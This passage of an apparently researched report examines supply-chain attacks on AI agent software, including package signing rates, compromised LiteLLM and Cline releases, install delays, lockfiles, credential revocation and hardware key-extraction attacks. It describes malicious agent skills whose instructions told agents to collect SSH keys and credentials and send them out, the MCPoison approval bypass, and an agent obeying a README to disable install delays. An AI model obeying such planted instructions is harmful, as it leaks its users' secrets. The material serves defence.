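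If OpenAI had kept the key in a hardware keystore, it would not have needed to rely on the order of events to rule out that the key had been copied. It would still have had to search the keystore's log for anything the malware had signed. The CA/Browser Forum's hardware rule does not cover certificates for Mac software, which Apple issues under its own rules.

The best-known theft of an identity-signing key happened in 2023. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, tokens signed with the key also worked for business and government email, so the group could forge a login for a chosen user without that user's password. The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated and counted 22 organizations and more than 500 people among the victims, including senior American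 officials. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and never established how the group got it. Microsoft has since moved its token-signing keys into hardware, which should prevent attackers from copying them.

Storing keys in hardware would have helped LiteLLM more with its logins than with its signing key, which the attacker did not need to copy. If GitHub had required a hardware-held key for each request, the attacker would have had to keep working through the agent platform, and LiteLLM could have ended the attack by shutting down that server. Until then, the attacker could still have used the owner's full permissions through the server, because LiteLLM had given them to an agent that only needed to propose changes.

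## How often releases are signed and checked

Signing protects an installation only if the publisher signs the release, the signature is valid, and the installer checks it before running the code. Researchers can measure the first two conditions because public registries show which releases have signatures, and anyone can test whether those signatures are valid. Installers run on users' machines, so evidence about whether they check signatures is mostly indirect.

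### Signatures before 2024

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, examined packages that had at least five versions between 2015 and 2023. They tested every signature they found on PyPI, Docker Hub and Hugging Face. On Maven Central, where nearly every file has a signature, they took a random sample of about 50,000 packages. Their results for 2023 were:

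| Registry | What maintainers sign | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | Image tags | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python) | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | Individual changes | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central has required signatures since 2005. PyPI stopped accepting the old kind of signature in May 2023, which lowers its signing rate for that year, but its rate for the whole period from 2015 was still only 1.2%.

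Over 99% of the failures on Maven Central and PyPI involved the public key. For 23.4% of PyPI's signatures from 2023, the researchers could not find the key on any of the four key servers they searched, and without the key a user can't tell a genuine signature from a forged one. Maven Central's figure overstates the problem a little, because the researchers also counted a signature as invalid if its key had expired by the time they checked. In about 83% of those cases, the key was still valid when the maintainer signed.

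The researchers counted every signature on Docker Hub as valid because its signing tool will not upload a faulty one, so the perfect score is little evidence of maintainers' skill. On Hugging Face, they relied on the site's own "verified" label because the company does not publish its users' public keys and declined to share them. Users could not check a model's signatures independently either. Of about 2 million changes to models in 2023, 296 had a valid signature, or about one in 6,800.

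Schorlemmer and colleagues also looked for events that changed how often people signed. Signing on PyPI fell after the registry removed prompts for it from its website in 2018. Signing on Docker Hub rose after the site began showing more information about each image in 2019. The SolarWinds attack had no discernible effect on signing in any registry, and neither did a break-in at Docker Hub that required more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts. The researchers conclude that a registry's rules matter more than news of attacks. This assumes Java, Python and container developers would otherwise behave alike, but the changes within PyPI and Docker Hub also support the conclusion.

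Outside Maven Central, a release was about 40 times as likely to have a signature if an earlier release of the same package had one. The researchers think this suggests that starting to sign is the hard part. It could also mean that a few careful maintainers sign every release and the rest never will.

### Provenance records in 2025 and 2026

PyPI introduced signed provenance records in November 2024. Because so many of the old signatures could not be verified, PyPI checks each record at upload and rejects any that fails (PyPI, 2024). Maintainers who use trusted publishing with PyPI's standard GitHub tool get a record automatically, so they no longer have to manage a key or remember to sign.

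When PyPI began supporting digital attestations, 20 of the 360 most popular packages had them, according to the forum announcement *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. PyPI (2025) reported that by the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, which accounted for more than 20% of the year's file uploads. Kalu and Davis put the registry's size at about 670,000 packages, so roughly 7% of projects had adopted trusted publishing. Its share of uploads is higher, probably because projects that publish often benefit most from automating their releases.

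Estimates of how many packages have provenance records differ widely. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) checked the latest release of packages in four registries. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled packages that had published at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. One developer's audit, *I audited the top 50 npm packages*, covered the packages with the most downloads in a week of April 2026.

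| Source | Packages examined | Share with a provenance record |
|---|---|---|
| Solarin and colleagues | All packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, latest release | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| *I audited the top 50 npm packages* | The 50 most-downloaded npm packages, latest release | 12% |
| Santos-Grueiro | Regularly updated npm packages, any release | 43% |
| Santos-Grueiro | Regularly updated PyPI packages, any release | 40% |

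Most of the difference comes from which packages each study counted. Registries contain many abandoned projects, which lower the first figure. In one of Santos-Grueiro's samples, only 13.7% of randomly chosen packages had published often enough to qualify. That study also counted a package if any of its releases had a record, so a project that made one record in 2024 and then returned to manual uploads would still count. The lower range better describes a package picked at random, while the higher figures better describe a library under active development. For a company deciding whether to demand records, the share among its own dependencies matters more than any of these figures.

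Counting releases instead of packages would mainly measure three packages in each of the three samples, because those packages accounted for 60% to 71% of npm releases. The word "signed" can also be misleading. npm's signing rate is 100% because npm signs every release with its own key, including the malicious version of Cline.

### Whether packages match their source

An independent rebuild can expose malicious code that a valid provenance record would not reveal. One example is the code in LiteLLM 1.107.0, which the project's own pipeline built in October 2026. Solarin and colleagues tested how often outsiders can reproduce a package using only information available through its registry, in a study of 34,005 packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems. Their software looked for the right source commit, rebuilt the package with standard commands and compared the result with the published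 files. It ignored differences that could not affect the code, such as timestamps and documentation.

Depending on the registry, between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds matched the published package. The share of all packages that matched must be lower, because many rebuilds were not completed. Between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages had no valid link to a source repository, and the most common obstacle for the rest was identifying the commit the maintainer had used. Provenance records include the commit, which helped, but the researchers attribute most of the better results for packages with these records to the tidier practices of the projects that adopt them.

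Most of the mismatches had ordinary causes, such as a build tool whose version the maintainer had not pinned or files that the pipeline generated. An operator who refused every package with a mismatch would therefore reject a lot of legitimate software. The test is more useful for tracking a package over time, because a package that stops matching its source after matching it for two years is worth investigating.

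### The naming error in npm's trusted publishing

Adopting trusted publishing can also make a package easier to attack. In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw that had left more than 1,500 npm packages open to takeover by anyone who registered the right GitHub name.

Maintainers who set up trusted publishing tell npm which GitHub repository may publish their package. As Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, explains, npm stored the repository's name. GitHub also gives each repository and each owner a permanent number that survives renaming, and it includes both numbers in the identity token that a pipeline sends to npm. npm ignored them. An invented example shows what could go wrong:

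1. The maintainers of a package register the repository acme/parser as its trusted publisher, but go on publishing by hand.
2. They rename their GitHub account from "acme" to "acme-labs", which makes the old name available.
3. An attacker registers "acme", creates a repository called "parser" and adds a workflow file with the name that npm expects.
4. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token. The token correctly names acme/parser, so npm lets the attacker publish.

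The attacker has stolen nothing and the token is genuine. The malicious release would also get a valid provenance record naming acme/parser, so a user who still expected the old name would accept it. Checking the permanent numbers would have caught the attack at the fourth step. PyPI's trust in GitLab account names has the same weakness.

Reports differ on which packages were exposed. Zorz says packages were exposed whenever a maintainer renamed, transferred or deleted the repository. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the attack worked only if nobody had ever published a version from that repository. The narrower account is more likely to be right because it quotes Golan Myers, the Bloom researcher, on this limit. If it is right, the flaw affected only projects that had set up trusted publishing but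 never used it. A survey of configurations would have counted these projects as adopters, but a survey of provenance records would not.

Together, the exposed packages had a little over a million downloads a month, an average of about 700 each. GitHub permanently retires the names of some popular repositories when their owner's account disappears, and Bloom left those out of its count. Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

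Bloom reported the problem on June 6. GitHub confirmed it three days later but did not announce a fix until October 2. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes through it. The first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say in its statement whether it had also tied configurations used before the change to their repositories' permanent identities.

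### Whether installers check

npm's *Viewing package provenance* describes verification as something a user can do after downloading a package. The website does make one check of its own. When someone opens a package's provenance page, npm looks for the source commit and repository, and displays an error if either has disappeared. An agent that installs packages from the command line never sees that page.

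The best available count of people who have turned on an automatic check is for pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages. Since November 2025, pnpm has offered a setting, still off by default, that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. For example, it would block a release without a provenance record if previous ones had one. Santos-Grueiro searched GitHub in September 2026 and found 4,516 public repositories, belonging to 2,645 owners, that had enabled the setting.

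That number can't be converted into a share of installations, because it leaves out private company projects and one repository may install packages once a month or a thousand times a day. Even on a generous estimate, though, the check is rare, given that Kalu and Davis put npm downloads at tens of billions a week.

Few users could require a provenance record for every package, because even among regularly updated npm packages, at least 57% have never had one. pnpm's setting avoids this problem by blocking a release only if its provenance is weaker than before, but it still blocks some legitimate releases. Santos-Grueiro turned the setting on and tried to install the latest versions of two groups of packages. It blocked 16 of 1,000 popular packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones.

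One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. The maintainers uploaded it by hand as a security fix for people still using an old version. Pnpm can't distinguish the fix from a release uploaded with a stolen token, because both lack the evidence that earlier releases had. A user who wants the fix has to make an exception, and 994 of the repositories in the study had done so.

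The setting also does little for packages that never had any evidence. Santos-Grueiro examined every npm malware advisory from April 2023 to September 2026, keeping established packages that attackers had taken over. Only 17.5% of these packages had earlier evidence that the setting could use. Low adoption by publishers therefore weakens the setting even for users who turn it on. In reconstructions of known attacks, pnpm flagged 17 releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them through by adding evidence of their own, because the setting compares the kind of evidence and not the identity behind it.

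A stricter check would compare the signer's identity from one release to the next. The simplest version of this check raised an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two keyless signatures, mainly because the certificate includes the branch or version tag name, which often changes with each release even when the repository and workflow do not. An installer would have to ignore that part of the identity for the check to be practical.

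Agents increase the number of installations that go through these unguarded commands. Bloom, which monitors dozens of organizations, estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports two or three direct installations a day on a developer's machine. That is fewer than 100 a month, so the two figures agree only if it is the rate for each of the five or more agents on the machine. The article also reports that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages exposed by the npm flaw. Bloom sells protection against this risk, and the organizations it monitors may not be typical.

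### Skills, MCP servers and models

The figures for npm and PyPI apply to agent frameworks and to the many MCP servers that developers publish there as ordinary packages. MCP server authors can use the same trusted publishing and provenance records as other package authors, but they might not do so at the same rate. The highest figures come from projects that have published regularly for more than two years, and most MCP servers are newer than that.

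Skills are a harder case because the basic format does not require a signature. In 2026, the security research group Zenity Labs uncovered an attack campaign on skills.sh, a public registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. According to TechRadar, the attackers copied existing skills and gave the copies similar names. The copies were harmless at first. Once they had many downloads, the attackers added instructions telling the agent to gather SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and package-manager tokens, and send them out.

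The 1.7 million installations of one family of skills include repeats, so far fewer people may have been affected. Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity reported, but anyone who had already installed one still had to delete it by hand.

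Signatures alone would have done little against this campaign. The attackers published from their own accounts, so they could have signed both the harmless first version and the malicious update with the same identity. Neither a check like pnpm's, which looks for a drop in evidence, nor a check for a changed signer would have flagged the update. The attackers also relied on a high download count, which users often take as a sign of safety. An operator who allowed only skills from approved publishers would have blocked the copies from the start. One who fixed each skill at a version that someone had read would have blocked only the update, which stole the credentials.

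Models are between the two. Hugging Face already supported signed changes in 2023, but almost nobody used them. OpenSSF's model-signing format, released in April 2025, fixes a weakness of the older method, which allowed an unsigned change to follow a signed one. The 2023 figures predate that format, so they don't measure its uptake. They suggest that few people will use a signing tool unless the registry requires or automates its use.

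### What practitioners can explain

Schorlemmer's method of counting signatures in registries shows what publishers do but not why, and it misses what happens inside companies. A company might sign every internal build and refuse to deploy anything unsigned without leaving a public trace. Interviews can fill some of that gap. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports interviews with practitioners whose organizations used Sigstore. They were asked which supply-chain attacks their team had encountered, at which stages it required signatures, what tool it had used before, and whether it had thought about switching.

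Kalu and Davis suggest why releases are so often signed but not verified, though theirs is a position paper, not an interview study. Signing helps only if publishers create signatures and users or intermediaries verify them, often at several points along the way, so neither side gains much by acting alone. Kalu and Davis add that incentives are limited and supporting infrastructure is uneven. Many developers also think the registry is enough protection because it already controls who can upload.

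The measurements support this account and point to a more practical reason. Publishers have to do far less than when they relied on stored keys, and those who use trusted publishing get a provenance record with almost no effort. Verification has not become much easier for users, who have to deal with blocked security fixes, missing records and lists of exceptions when they turn it on.

People in interviews can only report what they believe their systems do. In February 2026, Cline's staff believed they had deleted their exposed npm token and would have told an interviewer so. Only testing the token would have shown that it still worked. Interviewees are also few, and those who agree to discuss signing probably care about it more than most, so interviews can't establish how common signing and checking are. A better study would interview a set of companies and then, with their permission, test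 whether their installers refuse a harmless package with a bad signature.

Hardware attestation is difficult to measure from outside because a quote goes only to the verifier that requested it, whereas a registry publishes its signatures. Counting sales of computers with a TPM would give a large but uninformative number, because most of the protection depends on whether a service requests quotes and refuses access when one fails. Certificate authorities could supply better figures on code-signing keys kept in hardware. But since they may accept a customer's promise as proof, their records would show compliance with the rule more reliably than the keys' actual location.

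## What delay, pinning and revocation would have stopped

Few packages have provenance records and few installers check them, so users also need defences that work without the publisher's help. They can wait before installing a new release, or accept only files whose hashes they recorded earlier. If malware runs anyway, they can revoke the credentials it may have stolen.

### How long the malicious releases stayed online

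A waiting period works only if someone removes the malicious release before the wait ends. In the 2026 attacks on agent software, that took hours at most:

| Malicious release | Online (UTC) | Time online |
|---|---|---|
| Cline 2.3.0 on npm | February 17, 11:26 to 19:30 | About 8 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI | March 24, 10:39 to about 13:11 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | October 21, 11:39 to 13:23 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
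| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on Docker Hub | October 21, 11:46 to 14:20 | 2 hours 34 minutes |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 on PyPI | November 17, 20:35 to about 21:30 | At most 55 minutes |

Sources disagree on how long the malicious LiteLLM releases stayed on PyPI in March. The 40 minutes reported by Dholakia and Jaff and the 46 minutes in FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* are both too short. FutureSearch, which builds AI research agents and was itself a victim, says in *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) that one of its engineers downloaded version 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58, found the malware still in it and emailed PyPI. PyPI also dates the first report to 11:58, 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and says the quarantine came more than an hour after that report. The count of 46,996 downloads therefore covers only the start of the attack, and PyPI's total is over 119,000.

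### Waiting before installing

With a 24-hour waiting period, the installer would have skipped every release in the table. It compares each version's upload time with the current time and picks the newest one that is old enough. PyPI gives three days as an example and recommends setting the rule for the whole machine, so it covers every installation.

A machine-wide rule matters for agents because their tools often install software in the background. On the FutureSearch engineer's laptop, the code editor Cursor started an MCP server with uvx, a command that downloads and runs Python programs. The server depended on LiteLLM, so uvx fetched version 1.82.8 six minutes after the attacker uploaded it. With a three-day rule, uvx would have installed an older version.

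A waiting period set in a Python installer does not apply to container images, so it would not have stopped anyone from downloading LiteLLM's malicious image in October. PyPI also documents a command-line option that sets the wait to zero, which an agent could use if it followed instructions in a malicious README. An operator can prevent this by enforcing the wait on a company server that the agent must use for all downloads.

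The table also includes only attacks that somebody noticed within a day. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025) summarises security engineer William Woodruff's argument for waiting, which is that most attacks have only a few hours to work. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined lasted less than a week. The other two would have outlasted a seven-day wait.

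### If everyone waited

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait before installing a release rely on others to install it first and discover the malware. If everyone waited three days, the first victim's computer might crash three days later, with far more people installing the release at the same time.

The March attack supports this objection, since the first report to PyPI came from an engineer whose laptop had crashed because of a bug in the malware. Even after the crash, the coding agent helping the engineer first attributed it to a runaway process of its own.

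Other detections came too quickly to have depended on a crash like that. StepSecurity flagged the malicious Cline release after 14 minutes. In October, according to The Hacker News, Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reported the LiteLLM release about 26 minutes after it appeared. The report would have come just as quickly without any victims if Machluf found the release by scanning new uploads, but not if the alert came from a customer's infected machine.

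Many security companies scan new uploads, whether or not their customers install them. PyPI works with researchers who do this, and reports from some of them can trigger an automatic quarantine. PyPI used this system in March against the malicious release of Telnyx's package, but the release still stayed up for 3 hours 42 minutes. Scanners also miss some malware. Datadog, which makes a scanner, notes that such tools detect malware only if they have a rule for the signs it leaves.

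Waiting to install a release also helps after detection, because removal takes time. The Cline release stayed online for nearly eight hours after StepSecurity flagged it. In October, LiteLLM's staff learned of the attack shortly before 13:00, according to Wang, almost an hour after Machluf's report. PyPI removed the release 23 minutes later. About three quarters of the exposure on PyPI came after an outsider had reported the malware. Users who waited would have avoided that exposure even if detection had depended entirely on scanners.

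For now, plenty of people install new releases immediately. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations during the March attack were of the newest version. Paterson's objection would be more serious if waiting were the default everywhere, especially for quiet malware that scanners miss. Varying the wait between users would help, because a few would then install each release before the rest.

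### When waiting fails

An attacker who knows that users wait a week before installing a release can publish code that does nothing for eight days. The attacker behind LiteLLM 1.107.0 could have done this by leaving out the credential stealer and waiting to use the program that fetched new instructions every hour. Attackers used a similar delay with skills that they made malicious after the skills had become popular. The age of the harmless version would not protect a user who had installed it long before, though waiting to install the update could still have delayed the malicious code.

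The backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, was exposed only after any ordinary waiting period would have ended. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust, then put a backdoor in version 5.6.0, released on February 24, 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it 34 days later after noticing that logins on a test version of Debian Linux had become about half a second slower. A 30-day wait would have ended four days too early. Debian's stable edition never included the backdoor because it adopts new software much more slowly. But Freund found the backdoor by running a version of Debian that had adopted the release without such a wait, as we would expect from Paterson's argument.

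insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, doubts that waiting is a real solution to malicious packages. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that waiting can buy time but cannot create trust. Sonatype sells an alternative, a filter that quarantines suspicious releases, but xz supports its point. A month without complaints was weak evidence that version 5.6.0 was safe.

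Waiting also delays fixes. In October 2026, LiteLLM fixed a flaw that let anyone who could reach a company's proxy take it over as an administrator and, in some configurations, run code on the server. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (LiteLLM, 2026) explains that an attacker can now ask an AI model to find such a flaw by comparing the fixed code with the old code. LiteLLM therefore now assumes that attacks begin when a fix is released, rather than when the security advisory is published. A user who waits seven days to install new releases would be exposed for a week after attackers had the information they needed.

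According to PyPI, two popular tools for updating dependencies, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default. A fix published before its advisory would still have to wait, because the tools could not yet identify it as a security update.

LiteLLM gave the fix to enterprise customers, the only ones affected, through a private registry on October 6 and published it three weeks later. Users of the private registry also avoided the malicious release of October 21, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*. But LiteLLM's engineers had to build and test every release twice, and the company kept the fix secret a week longer than planned because some customers were slow to upgrade. LiteLLM considers the arrangement unsustainable in that form and plans to build a permanent replacement.

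### Pinning and lockfiles

A user who pins a package tells the installer exactly which version to use. If the user also specifies the file's hash, the installer refuses any other file, even one with the right name and version number. A lockfile does this for a whole project by listing the version and hash of every package, including the dependencies of dependencies. PyPI warns that the output of "pip freeze", which many developers use as a lockfile, is not one because it contains no hashes.

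A project with a lockfile made before March 24 would have kept installing a clean version of LiteLLM throughout the attack. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version rules that allowed the malicious versions. The most common rule, used by 1,388 packages, set a minimum version but no maximum.

A lockfile protects the project that contains it, but not people who install that project as a package. On the FutureSearch engineer's laptop, one project required a LiteLLM version below 1.77.3 and stayed clean, while the MCP server accepted the newest version and installed the malware.

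Pinning to a name or tag is much weaker than pinning to a hash because whoever controls the tag can point it at something else. When TeamPCP moved the tags on Trivy's GitHub Action, pipelines that used those tags ran malicious code although their own files had not changed. A pipeline that named the commit by its hash would have kept running the old code. In October, the LiteLLM image tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" pointed to malware for a time, but an image pinned by hash would have stayed the same.

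A hash covers only the file it describes, so pinning a script does not protect the newest version of another program that the script downloads. Pinning also does not help if the file is already malicious. A developer who created a lockfile at 11:00 on March 24 could have recorded the malware's hash as the correct one. To reduce that risk, LiteLLM published the hashes of its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 after comparing them with the source code.

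Companies can apply the same control to all their machines with a private mirror, a server that holds copies of packages. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends a mirror that serves only vetted versions. Agents then receive only those versions, provided the network also blocks the public registry. Someone has to keep the mirror up to date, and the company must delete any malicious release stored there, because removal from PyPI does not affect the mirror's copy.

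### A tool approved by name: MCPoison

Users can make the same mistake with permissions as with packages. In August 2025, the security company Check Point disclosed a flaw in Cursor that it called MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136). Cursor asked users to approve each MCP server listed in a project's configuration file, but then remembered the approval by the server's name and did not check whether the command had changed. An attacker who could edit a shared project could exploit this as follows:

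1. The attacker adds a harmless MCP server to the project's configuration.
2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor and approves the server.
3. The attacker keeps the name but replaces the command with a malicious one.
4. The colleague downloads the latest changes and opens the project. Cursor runs the new command without asking, and does so again each time the project opens.

A waiting period would not have prevented this because no new package was involved. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3 by asking for approval again after any change to the configuration. Checking the entry against a hash of the approved version would have the same effect.

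The command that started the MCP server on the FutureSearch laptop did not have to change to install LiteLLM 1.82.8, because it used uvx to fetch a package whose dependencies were not pinned. To approve the code that will run, a user has to pin both the command and the hashes of everything it downloads.

### Revocation and rotation

To rotate a credential is to replace it with a new one, and to revoke it is to make the service refuse the old one. People often use "rotate" for both, but for many credentials the first does not cause the second:

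| Credential | Effect of creating a new one | What shuts the thief out |
|---|---|---|
| Database password | Usually replaces the old password | Changing the password and closing open connections |
| SSH key | None on the old key | Removing the old public key from every server and account |
| Model provider's API key | Usually none on the old key | Deleting the old key in the provider's settings |
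| Cloud access key | Usually none on the old key | Disabling the old key and ending sessions started with it |

Services let two keys work at once so that customers can switch without an outage. If a customer switches to the new key but forgets to revoke the old one, the agent works normally and the thief can still use the stolen copy of the old key.

After running a malicious release, an operator should work in this order:

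1. Disconnect the machine and save the malicious files for investigators.
2. Rebuild the machine, or remove the malware and clear the installer's stored packages before installing anything. The FutureSearch engineer deleted the malicious files, reopened Cursor and found that the package had run again.
3. List every credential the machine could reach. LiteLLM includes cloud keys, SSH keys, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and anything in environment variables or configuration files. On the FutureSearch laptop, an MCP configuration file alone held passwords for two databases and a token for a monitoring service.
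4. From a clean machine, create replacements and revoke the originals, starting with the most powerful.
5. Try the old credentials and confirm that each service refuses them.
6. Search for accounts, keys and pipeline changes that the thief may have added, since they can survive the revocation of the stolen key.

It is usually better to revoke a powerful credential before replacing it, even if this causes an outage, because a thief may try it within hours, as happened in October. LiteLLM followed this principle in its recovery. According to Wang, as soon as LiteLLM suspected that GitHub accounts had been stolen, it removed every member from its GitHub organization except one account it could trust.

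Step five would have exposed both missed revocations behind the attacks on Cline and LiteLLM. An expiry date also helps when a revocation is missed. If LiteLLM's master key had expired 90 days after it leaked in May, it would have stopped working in August, more than six weeks before the attacker used it. Such an expiry date would not have helped Trivy, because according to Akamai (2026) the attackers used a token stolen only three weeks earlier.

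Operators may also have to revoke keys after an attack on a supplier, even if they have installed nothing malicious. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) describes six suppliers that disclosed that secrets had leaked, all within about a week in October 2026. One was Zeabur, a service that runs customers' applications. It had replaced credentials after a breach in August but missed administrator tokens that had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024. In October, an attacker using leaked internal credentials read about 3.2 million stored settings from 321,810 accounts. Such settings often contain API keys and database passwords, so customers needed to know which keys they had stored there. An operator who gives every supplier a separate key can revoke the exposed one without interrupting agents running elsewhere.

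## Laboratory attacks on hardware protection and their prices

An operator who keeps an agent's keys in a TPM or another hardware keystore should have fewer stolen keys to revoke. But researchers have bypassed that protection, as well as the hardware attestation that TPMs and trusted execution environments (TEEs) provide. Many of their attacks need less than $1,000 of equipment and brief physical access to the machine, while others need only control of its software.

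### A disk key on exposed wires

A Windows laptop with BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, can seal its disk key to the TPM, which releases the key when approved software starts. If the TPM is a separate chip, the key then crosses the motherboard on wires that anyone who opens the laptop can reach. *Beating Bitlocker In 43 Seconds* (Fabio, 2024) describes how a researcher known as Stacksmashing read a key from those wires in 43 seconds with less than $10 of hardware. Microsoft had said that such an attack took skill and lengthy access. That time excludes designing the tool, but Stacksmashing published the design, so later attackers can skip that step.

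The TPM correctly released a secret to the approved system, but the attacker intercepted it. The attack would have exposed any agent tokens stored on the disk, but not a signing key that never leaves the chip.

Computer makers can avoid the exposed wires by running the TPM as firmware inside the processor. Owners can also set a PIN that the TPM requires before it releases the key. Researchers have attacked both defences.

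### Firmware TPMs

AMD's firmware TPM runs on a small security processor inside the main one and keeps its data, encrypted, in the flash chip that also holds the start-up firmware. *faulTPM* (2023) describes an attack that disturbs the processor's power supply to cause an error in the security processor, which lets the attacker extract a secret unique to that chip. The attacker can then decrypt everything the TPM has stored, with or without the PIN. The attack takes two to three hours of physical access. TechSpot's *Researchers fully compromise AMD fTPM, confirming voltage fault injection vulnerability* reports that the equipment costs about $200 and that AMD's oldest Zen chips have an unpatchable flaw that an attacker can exploit with just a flash programmer.

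This is more serious than a leaked disk key, because the attacker gets copies of private keys that should never have left the TPM. But the secret unlocks only one processor's TPM, so the attacker has to repeat the attack on each laptop.

A newer attack guesses the PIN. A six-digit PIN has only a million possible values, so it is secure only if the TPM counts wrong guesses and locks itself after a few. A firmware TPM stores this count in the flash chip. *Hello Again* (Seifert, 2026) shows how an attacker can attach a low-cost device to that chip and restore the old count after each batch of guesses. Newer computers have a counter that should prevent this, but flash chips from the market leader, Winbond, can leak the key that protects the counter, and AMD's firmware does not check that the counter has gone up.

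凤凰网's *Windows BitLocker加密被破！原本破解要19年* (2026) reports a test on a laptop with an Intel processor in which the team took 236 guesses, over 6 minutes 55 seconds, to find a six-digit PIN it had chosen itself. At that rate, about 1.76 seconds per guess, trying all million PINs would take 20 days, compared with 19 years under the normal lockout. Finding an eight-digit PIN would take up to five and a half years, so owners can largely fix the problem by choosing a longer PIN. AMD has published a security bulletin about the flaw in its firmware.

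A thief who guesses the Windows sign-in PIN can also use the laptop's hardware-held keys and log in to company services. Guessing a four-digit PIN takes at most 40 hours. If the owner reports the theft the same day, the company can revoke the laptop's access before the thief is likely to guess the PIN, though it can't stop the thief from reading the disk later.

### Why encrypted memory leaks

TEEs in cloud servers encrypt a program's memory so that the cloud provider cannot read it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current designs mix the memory address into the encryption:

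ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The same data therefore encrypts to different ciphertext at different addresses, but to the same ciphertext at any one address until the key changes. Suppose an agent writes "approve" or "reject" to the same address after each decision. An observer who can see only the ciphertext will see one of two patterns each time. Once the observer learns what one decision was, they can work out every other decision from the patterns.

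This works when the data has few possible values. Programs often write small numbers padded with zeros, and cryptographic code may handle a secret a few bits at a time. If it writes four bits at a time to one address, the observer needs a dictionary of only 16 entries, whereas a dictionary for a 16-byte block of random data would need 2^128, which is too many to build.

Attestation keys are especially vulnerable to this kind of leak because of how their signatures work. AMD's and Intel's processors sign with ECDSA, a standard method in which the signer picks a new secret number k for every signature. The private key is d, the hash of the message is h, and n is a fixed public number. The signature consists of r, which the signer computes from k, and s:

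s = (h + r × d) / k (mod n)

Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to find the private key:

d = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)

As a toy example, let n be 23, and take a signature with r = 9 and s = 18 on a message with h = 4. An attacker who learns that k was 5 computes 18 × 5 − 4 = 86, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. The private key is 7, because 9 × 7 = 63 leaves the same remainder. Real keys are far too large to guess, but an attacker who knows k can recover the key from a single signature with the same easy calculation.

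A chip maker could prevent the leak by changing the encryption every time the processor writes to memory. Intel's SGX, an older TEE that protects part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine, did this in its version for personal computers. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel has discontinued that version, partly because of its effect on performance, and describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic.

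### Attacks through the memory slot

Most of these attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system or hypervisor. The prices below cover equipment only:

| Attack | Target | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | $10 | Access to protected memory |
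| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | $50 | Reading and writing of SGX memory; corruption or replay of encrypted memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | About $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; secret keys from AMD's protected machines |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 | False measurements in genuine TDX quotes; a victim's memory |

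BadRAM, the only attack in the table without an interposer, makes a memory module report twice its real size. Two addresses then lead to the same memory location, and the attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, according to KU Leuven, the university where part of the team works. Battering RAM evades start-up checks by behaving normally until the server is running. SecurityWeek gives prices for both attacks.

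WireTap uses the ciphertext dictionary. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the equipment from second-hand electronics. They extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

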